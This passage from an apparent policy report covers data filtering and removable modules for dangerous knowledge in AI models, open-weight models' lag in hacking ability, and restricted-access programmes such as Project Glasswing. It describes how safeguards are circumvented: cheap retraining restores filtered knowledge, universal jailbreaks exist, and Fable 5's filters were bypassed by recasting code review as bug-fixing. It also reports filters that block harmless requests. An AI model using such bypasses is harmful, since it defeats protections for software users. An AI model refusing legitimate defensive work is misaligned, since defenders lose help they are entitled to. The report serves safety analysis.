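Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 could rank mutations in human viruses by their effects. They scored the rankings by their correlation with laboratory results, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. About 29 chip-hours of further training raised the score from 0.03 to 0.16, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Evo 2 seems to have had some of this ability from the start. Its internal signals contained about as much information on the mutations' effects before the extra training as after it, although its normal output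 did not show this before the training.

However, a score of 0.16 is low, and matching an unfiltered model means little if that model is also weak. Wei and colleagues write that Evo 2's abilities are still limited and not readily exploitable for harm. They think developers should not rely on filtering alone, though they do not consider it useless.

Their study could not show what Evo 2 would have been like without the filter, because no unfiltered version exists. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) avoided this problem by comparing models trained with and without filtering. The models had the same design as ESM-2, a widely used protein model, and came in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The broadest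 removed all viral proteins and closely related proteins from other organisms, which together made up 4.8% of the data.

Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. An unfiltered protein model gets better at predicting mutations in viral proteins as it grows, but one trained without viral data misses most of that improvement. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered model improved 36% as much as the unfiltered one on viral proteins, though the true figure could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. On other proteins, it improved 99% as much.

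Further training on the missing sequences almost entirely restored the lost ability at every size. The smallest models recovered so fast that the team could not measure precisely how much training they needed. The largest needed at most 20 hours on one data-centre chip, which would cost about $80. Larger models learned more from each step but needed more training in total because they had more to catch up on.

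These costs could rise as models grow. Restoring a model's basic ability to predict viral proteins cost three to six times as much at 3 billion weights as at 650 million, roughly in line with the increase in size. If that continued, a model a hundred times larger than the largest in the study would cost about $8,000 to restore. This is a rough projection from one design, and Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model at each size and setting. They think the cost might become an obstacle for much larger models.

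### Why the findings differ

*Deep Ignorance* is more encouraging about filtering than the studies of biological models are, partly because the measures differed. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with other safeguards and found that it lasted more than ten times as long. Maiwald and colleagues estimated how much an attacker would have to pay to reverse it. For the *Deep Ignorance* models, their estimate was less than $100, provided that the attacker already had suitable data. By that measure, the text models and the largest protein model were about equally easy to restore.

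The proviso about data is important. The sequences of many viruses are in public databases, already sorted and in a form a model can learn from. Maiwald and colleagues consider it reasonable to leave the cost of finding them out of estimates for protein models. For a language model, an attacker might have to collect scattered documents and judge which are correct, which requires some of the expertise the model was supposed to replace. A filter may therefore protect a language model better than a protein model even if the computing costs the same.

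Another reason is that species of the same genus have similar genes. A model trained on several of these species can infer the genes of one left out of its training data, which explains the fast recovery in the test by Wei and colleagues. More distantly related species have less similar genes. Maiwald and colleagues likewise found that their models needed data from the viral families in question and did not readily acquire the ability from other families. They therefore suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data as well as to models. By the same logic, leaving out a whole field of knowledge should protect a model better than leaving out a narrow topic while keeping related ones, a pattern that Casper and colleagues see in the research so far.

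The pattern may also explain why OpenAI's cut had so little effect. Halving the number of biology papers in the training data still leaves most of the important facts somewhere in it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on the subject. This explanation is a guess, and Casper and colleagues warn that precise comparisons are difficult because developers seldom disclose how much they filtered.

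### Storing dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces one model with the same gaps in its knowledge for everyone. A developer that wants to offer a more knowledgeable version to vetted scientists would have to train a second model, which is prohibitively expensive for frontier models. Several research teams have therefore looked for a way to get both versions from one training run.

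The idea goes back to *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). During normal training, an algorithm calculates for each example how every weight should change. These changes are called gradients. With gradient routing, the developer reserves some weights for a sensitive subject and lets examples about that subject change mainly or only those weights. After training, the developer can set the reserved weights to zero, which removes most of what the model learned about the subject. An unaltered copy keeps the knowledge and can go to trusted users.

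Shilov and colleagues tested a version of this method on a model with 254 million weights. They trained it on the English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of the network for biology. After they removed that part, restoring the model's biology knowledge to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of further biology training, compared with 13 million after a common unlearning method. It also took 92 million tokens with the strictest data filter they tried, but that filter had removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well, and the model with the removable part knew more about those subjects.

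Gradient routing also tolerates mistakes in sorting the data, which are unavoidable with billions of documents. When a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it. With gradient routing, the reserved part of the model already specialises in the subject, so it tends to absorb what the model learns from missed documents. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories, treated Spanish as the forbidden subject, and deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text unmarked. After they removed the reserved part, the rest of the model had learned only as much from 144 million unmarked tokens as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million.

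The method slowed training. On the Wikipedia data, their model took about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same level of general knowledge.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their team, mostly from the company AE Studio, added small modules for virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language to the layers of a model. The output of each layer is a sum:

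output = core + m₁ × module₁ + m₂ × module₂ + m₃ × module₃ + m₄ × module₄

Each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core handles general knowledge and is always on. Text about virology always trains the virology module, and in the main experiment it also trained the core about half the time. This improved the model's knowledge of virology but made the separation between module and core less complete. The team sometimes switched on a random module during general training so that the core would work equally well with or without it.

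Four modules allow 16 combinations, so a hospital could have a model with virology but not cyber security, and a security company could have the reverse. The experiments focused on five versions, which together took a fifth of the computing that five separate filtered models would have needed. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as filtering out its subject from the start. The gap between models with and without the knowledge widened as the models grew.

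Roland and colleagues measure what a model has learned as a share of normal training. A score of 0.6 for virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. When half of the training data had no labels, models trained with their method scored 0.60 on the subjects it was meant to remove, compared with 0.85 for filtering. In small models, much of the score comes from grammar and common words, which a model can learn from any text, so a model can score this high even when it lacks knowledge of the subject.

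A developer could switch the modules on only for approved customers of a closed service. For an open release, it could delete the modules before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers. People who download the open model would then have no module to reactivate, although they could still try to teach the model the missing subject.

It is not yet clear how well the method would resist such an attempt. Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens to attack their models, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*, and expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They had not tested the method on frontier-sized models or studied what happens when a developer later trains the model to follow instructions. Their scores also measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it can carry out a dangerous task.

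This matters particularly for cyber security. The cyber security module learned from research papers, but finding flaws in software also depends on general programming skill, which almost every user wants. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible, with any method, to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap too much. The problem arose in practice in late 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot removed hacking data from its model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

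## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones, 2025 to 2026

No safeguard has yet reliably withstood a capable attacker once a model's weights are published, so it matters a great deal how soon open-weight models match the best closed ones. Estimates from 2026 put the lag at about two to ten months. They differ mainly because researchers tested different things and started counting from different days. The estimates for hacking ability agree more closely than they first appear to.

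### Turning test scores into months

In the basic method, researchers give open and closed models the same tests, find the earliest closed model that scored as well as the open one, and subtract the release dates. If an open-weight model from June matches a closed model from February, the gap is four months.

Models rarely match on every test, so researchers need a way to combine the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives the chance that model i completes task j as:

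p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which puts models on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests. CAISI sets the scale so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek had a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

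The lag also depends on the date it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days, the time since Claude Fable 5.1 came out.

Both figures measure past lags. Defenders would rather know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model, but nobody can measure that until it happens. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, makes this distinction and measures only the past lag.

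### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro from April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June, in two ways. It first gave them 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. AISI judged 18 suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years in the field, 19 for people with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at a task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens on each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

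The other test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps in sequence, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking.

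The published gap of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. On the range, DeepSeek was more than seven months behind. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Comparing the two estimates suggests the gap narrowed, but they overlap and the new one is based on a single leading model.

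The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token attempt on the range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 a task and GLM cost $6.12. AISI ran the open models through other suppliers, so actual costs may differ. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts help if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

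AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks have no defenders, and setting off alarms does not count against a model. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

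The study also gives no basis for predicting the next gap, because GLM-5.2 matched models from before some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made those jumps in April 2026.

### Other measurements of hacking ability

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result with different tests. It found the model about as capable as Opus 4.6 at hacking, a gap of four months, and about as capable as GPT-5.2 overall, a gap of six months. One of the tests was ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and scores how far the model gets towards a working exploit for each. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

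Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2 came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running an attacker's own code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The best US models did so for 20 on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these results into a lag in months. They had run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

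Kimi K3 did, however, complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given initial access. The two best closed models had completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. This difference matters less if an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. But one success in ten is a very rough estimate of the true rate, and early failures on a real network might alert somebody.

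In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch combines many hacking tests into one index. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best closed models each scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

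The gap appears to have grown since July in Epoch's figure because Epoch counted back from October rather than from GLM-5.3's release in August. Counting from the release, as AISI does, gives a gap of roughly four to five months, which is within AISI's range.

Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and estimated that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It measured a model's ability by how long the tasks it can handle take people. Since 2024 that length has also doubled every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. The results depended heavily on how many tokens the testers allowed. Raising the limit from 2 million to 10 million increased the length of tasks GPT-5.3-Codex could handle from 3.1 hours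 to 10.5 hours.

A reasonable estimate is that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking in mid-2026, and by longer in long attacks and in building exploits. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that the gap had broadly held.

### Why general tests give other answers

Tests of general ability often show shorter gaps. Raschka's three-month figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. By the same measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. An online chart by yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses another Artificial Analysis index and puts GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind. CAISI estimates much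 longer gaps in overall ability.

The two models that AISI tested show how much the answer depends on the test:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro, months behind | GLM-5.2, months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Tests chosen by the developer | about 2 | no figure |
| General index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 5 | 4 |
| Combined hacking tests (CAISI) | no figure | 4 |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | more than 7 | almost 7 |
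| Combined tests in several fields (CAISI) | about 8 | 6 |

DeepSeek's own report made V4 Pro look about as capable as models released two months earlier. CAISI found it similar in capability to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results, and some of the tests were not public.

Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, because the questions end up in training data. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on nine public sets of tests and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. It speculates that the gap in real work is larger still, because the big closed developers have more business customers and get more feedback from them.

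Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, researchers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose setups may slightly reduce the models' performance. Hosting does not explain CAISI's result for DeepSeek, because CAISI ran the model on servers it controlled and reproduced one of the developer's published scores as a check.

A test also stops separating models once they all do well on it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes some of the confusion about Mythos Preview to this problem. Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but both were close to the maximum score on many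 of the older tests. For the same reason, SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues against using one fixed set of tests to judge models from different years.

Averages can also hide a single test on which a model does dramatically worse, as Nathan Lambert, who helps develop open models at the research institute Ai2, warned in his newsletter Interconnects. Kimi K3, for example, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. It still failed at the last stage of all 41 exploits, which a reader of those results would not have expected.

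Even within security work, the gap varies by task. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. CAISI, however, found it well behind at turning flaws into exploits. Tests of complete attacks are therefore a much better guide than a general index to when open models will threaten a network.

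All these comparisons use models that were already available to the public or selected customers. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### Refusals and the evidence on biology

CAISI and AISI tested the closed models with their filters switched off to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers get the filtered version, which can be less useful to an attacker than a weaker model that answers everything.

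The safety non-profit SaferAI found that the open model GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking tests on it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both fields. For a person without special access, GLM-5.2 could well have been a more capable hacking tool than Opus 4.7. Some other closed models offer less protection than Opus 4.7. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are inputs that get around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request.

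In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-development tasks that didn't state one. This may explain why SaferAI saw no refusals, if its tasks were worded as ordinary technical work. Attackers have no reason to state a malicious purpose, so the tasks without a stated one are the better guide to misuse. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting the attacks in the joint test.

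The evidence on biology is much weaker. SaferAI's figure of "a few months" is loose. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than US ones. CAISI recorded whether the models answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so its results don't measure a gap in ability. AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other fields.

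OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss allows a rough estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in biology. The retrained model roughly matched o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, on one set of biology tests, but it did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests. None of these results measures the gap the way it has been measured for hacking.

### Who can run the leading open models

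The best open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form that takes one byte per weight, or about 750 gigabytes in total, more than ten times the size of gpt-oss-120b. The H200, one of the data-centre chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone takes six H200s.

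Attackers can rent this hardware instead of buying it. CAISI used rented cloud servers, and Irregular, a security company, hosted GLM-5.2 itself. A group with some money and technical staff could do the same. People with less money can pay a hosting company for each request, at prices like the $46 for an attempt on AISI's range, but then the company can monitor what they do. The size of the models mainly keeps out people who have little money and also need secrecy.

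Smaller models may remove that obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models of any kind within a year. That same month, Artificial Analysis rated gpt-oss-20b the most intelligent model that could run on such a card (quoted in Willison, 2025). If the estimate also held for hacking ability, a gaming computer could run a model comparable to Mythos Preview by about April 2027.

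That is a forecast from general tests, which tend to make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Long attacks may be especially difficult for small models, since even large ones go off course during them. But developers are publishing capable models in smaller sizes. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes one from Z.ai with 320 billion weights, less than half as many as GLM-5.2, though still too many for a home computer.

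### What distillation adds

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is usually much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, so it can shorten the gap between a closed model and those trailing it. Distillation can also transfer abilities from a large model to a small one. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also published several small models that it had trained on R1's outputs.

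How much the leading Chinese models gained from distilling American ones is disputed. Graphistry's researchers suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not reply to Axios. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The article suggests that if those outputs mostly covered general knowledge and programming, this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly on exploits.

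The scores fit that explanation but do not prove the accusation, because a developer that had simply concentrated on programming could get the same pattern. The timing is also tight, since Fable 5 came out about five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and was unavailable for almost three of those weeks. If Moonshot did use Fable 5's outputs, it probably did so late in training.

If distillation matters as much as the accusers think, safeguards on closed models could make the gap in hacking last longer than the gap in general ability, since rivals can't train on exploits that a model refuses to write. Publishing the weights removes this protection too, because rivals can then collect as many outputs as they like.

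### When a lead protects anyone

Even without distillation, abilities spread as training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and algorithms, which reduce the cost of training a model to a given level. More developers can afford to reach that level (the access effect), and every developer, including the richest, can reach a higher level with the same money (the performance effect).

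If the cost of a given ability falls tenfold, a company with $10 million can train a model that used to cost $100 million. But a leader that still spends $100 million gets a model that would have cost $1 billion. More companies have the original ability, but the leader is still ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore expected the largest investors to discover new dangerous abilities first, and advised governments to prepare defences for when those abilities become widely available.

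Whether the leader's advantage protects others depends on the type of attack. When attackers and defenders are both searching for unknown software flaws, it matters whose model is better. If a software maker uses the best closed model to search its code in April, and its customers install the fixes by August, an attacker with an open-weight model in September will find fewer flaws left. A defender can keep benefiting this way as long as it has access to a better model and acts on what it finds.

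Other attacks only require the attacker's model to reach a certain level of capability. Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network, and closed models that do so more reliably do not make that network safer. The same would be true of a model that could guide someone through making a known virus, and closed models' lead of four to seven months may be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

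## Restricted access as a head start for defenders, April to June 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. The company gave selected organisations access so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. A week later, OpenAI expanded a broader programme for security workers. In June, the US government intervened in the decision about who could use such models.

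### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, to its skill at programming and reasoning. In a few weeks of testing, the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times.

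Anthropic reasoned that other developers would soon have comparable models and that some might release them without effective safeguards. The flaws were already in the software, so defenders would be better off finding them first. Anthropic also thought its safeguards were not yet good enough for a general release, and planned to test new ones on a less capable model. The independent developer Simon Willison agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

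Anthropic named its programme Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners were mostly large technology and security companies, such as Microsoft, Apple, Google and CrowdStrike, but also included the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The company offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

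On June 2 Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, a forecast that the release of GLM-5.3 in August would help to test.

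### What the partners found and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22 reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

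The update gives no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. It gives figures for a separate project, in which Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source programs. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws from that search to the programs' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic accepts that public models can find many flaws, but considers Mythos Preview better at finding the subtlest ones and at exploiting them. Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench supports the claim about exploits. Anthropic said that publishing the details before users had installed the fixes would put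 those users at risk. Withholding details until then is normal practice in computer security, but it leaves outsiders unable to check most of the results.

### The four parts of a head start

To benefit from a head start over open-weight models, defenders have to find a flaw, confirm that it is real, write a fix and get the fix installed. If H is the length of the head start, a flaw is closed in time only if:

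t(find) + t(confirm) + t(fix) + t(install) < H

A better model greatly shortens the search but may do much less to shorten the other three terms. The running totals that Anthropic (2026) publishes for its open-source work show which steps take the most time. By November 2, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws.

To confirm a flaw, a security specialist reproduces it, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the suggestions, about a sixth, and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic calls this human review the bottleneck in the process. It also sends some findings to maintainers without review, in some cases because the maintainers ask for them. These unreviewed findings made up 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by November, which left maintainers to do much of the checking.

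Even a confirmed flaw may be less serious than the model's rating indicates. Patrick Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), written for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, examined Anthropic's public record after almost five months. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic reported 421 fixes in its summary but only 202 in its detailed list.

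Writing fixes has been slow. Maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws by May 22, according to figures Alan Coopersmith relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). By November 2 they had fixed 629 of 5,087. The share fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. Anthropic put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only flaws already fixed.

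Companies can fix flaws faster in their own code because they don't have to report them to an outside volunteer and wait for a reply. Business customers of Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests fixes, used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

The last step is for users to install the fix. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it. The delay between release and installation is called the patch gap. Security researchers usually wait about 45 days after a fix comes out before publishing details of the flaw, to give users time to update. Models like Mythos Preview make the patch gap more dangerous because they reduce the time and money an attacker needs to exploit a known flaw.

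A count of flaws found overstates protection because it can include false alarms and minor problems, and it rises whether or not anyone installs a fix. It also does not show how many flaws remain. Counts of fixes understate protection, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. The totals from Anthropic's own search also leave out flaws that its partners fix. A better measure would be the share of exposed computers on which attackers can no longer exploit serious flaws, but none of these programmes reports this.

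### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI chose to admit far more people. It had started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and announced on April 14 that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations getting Mythos Preview. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to admit people by objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and to automate the process over time.

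By May the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a flaw that was already public. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a working demonstration of the flaw and offered safer help, such as a program to detect affected versions. For a vetted user, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration and a test server to try it on, but declined to use it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also helped with the live website. OpenAI reserved this model for specialised work such as penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises someone to attack its systems to find weaknesses.

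OpenAI still blocked vetted users' requests to steal passwords, spread malicious software or break into other people's systems. It monitored use and could restrict customers whose activity it could not see. From June 1 it required individuals with access to its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, since anyone who stole such an account would get the same access.

GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in that it refused fewer requests, and OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable. The public therefore had access to a model with nearly the same ability but stricter safeguards, and an attacker who got past those safeguards would have had nearly the same capability as a vetted defender. By contrast, the public had no access to the model in Project Glasswing.

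On May 11 OpenAI launched Daybreak, which combines its models with a tool that scans and repairs code and with security companies' products, as IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* reports. In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, removes the filters around the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to perform better at some specialised tasks, including finding unknown flaws.

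The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with the filters off, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Almost all of Sol's refusals on this test must therefore have come from its training, so OpenAI needed a separately trained model to complete such requests for specialists.

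### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public for the first time. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but comes with strong safeguards, while only trusted partners could use Mythos 5. A week earlier Anthropic had written that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards good enough for such a release. It doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch, and it set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless.

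Researchers at Amazon found a way round these filters, and the government learned of their report. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. The order cited national security but gave no specific details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic responded by shutting down access for all customers, including the American defenders in Project Glasswing.

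Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has helped write international standards for reporting flaws, read the researchers' paper after Anthropic shared it with her. She describes their method in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took programs with flaws that were already known or that they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes, which took several manual steps.

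Moussouris objected that this was what a defender would ask. Programmers have to find a flaw, repair it and check that the repair works, and a test of the repair may closely resemble an attack. She argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. She added that the order did nothing about foreign and open-weight models, many of which she expected to match Fable 5 within months. According to Techzine, more than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the order.

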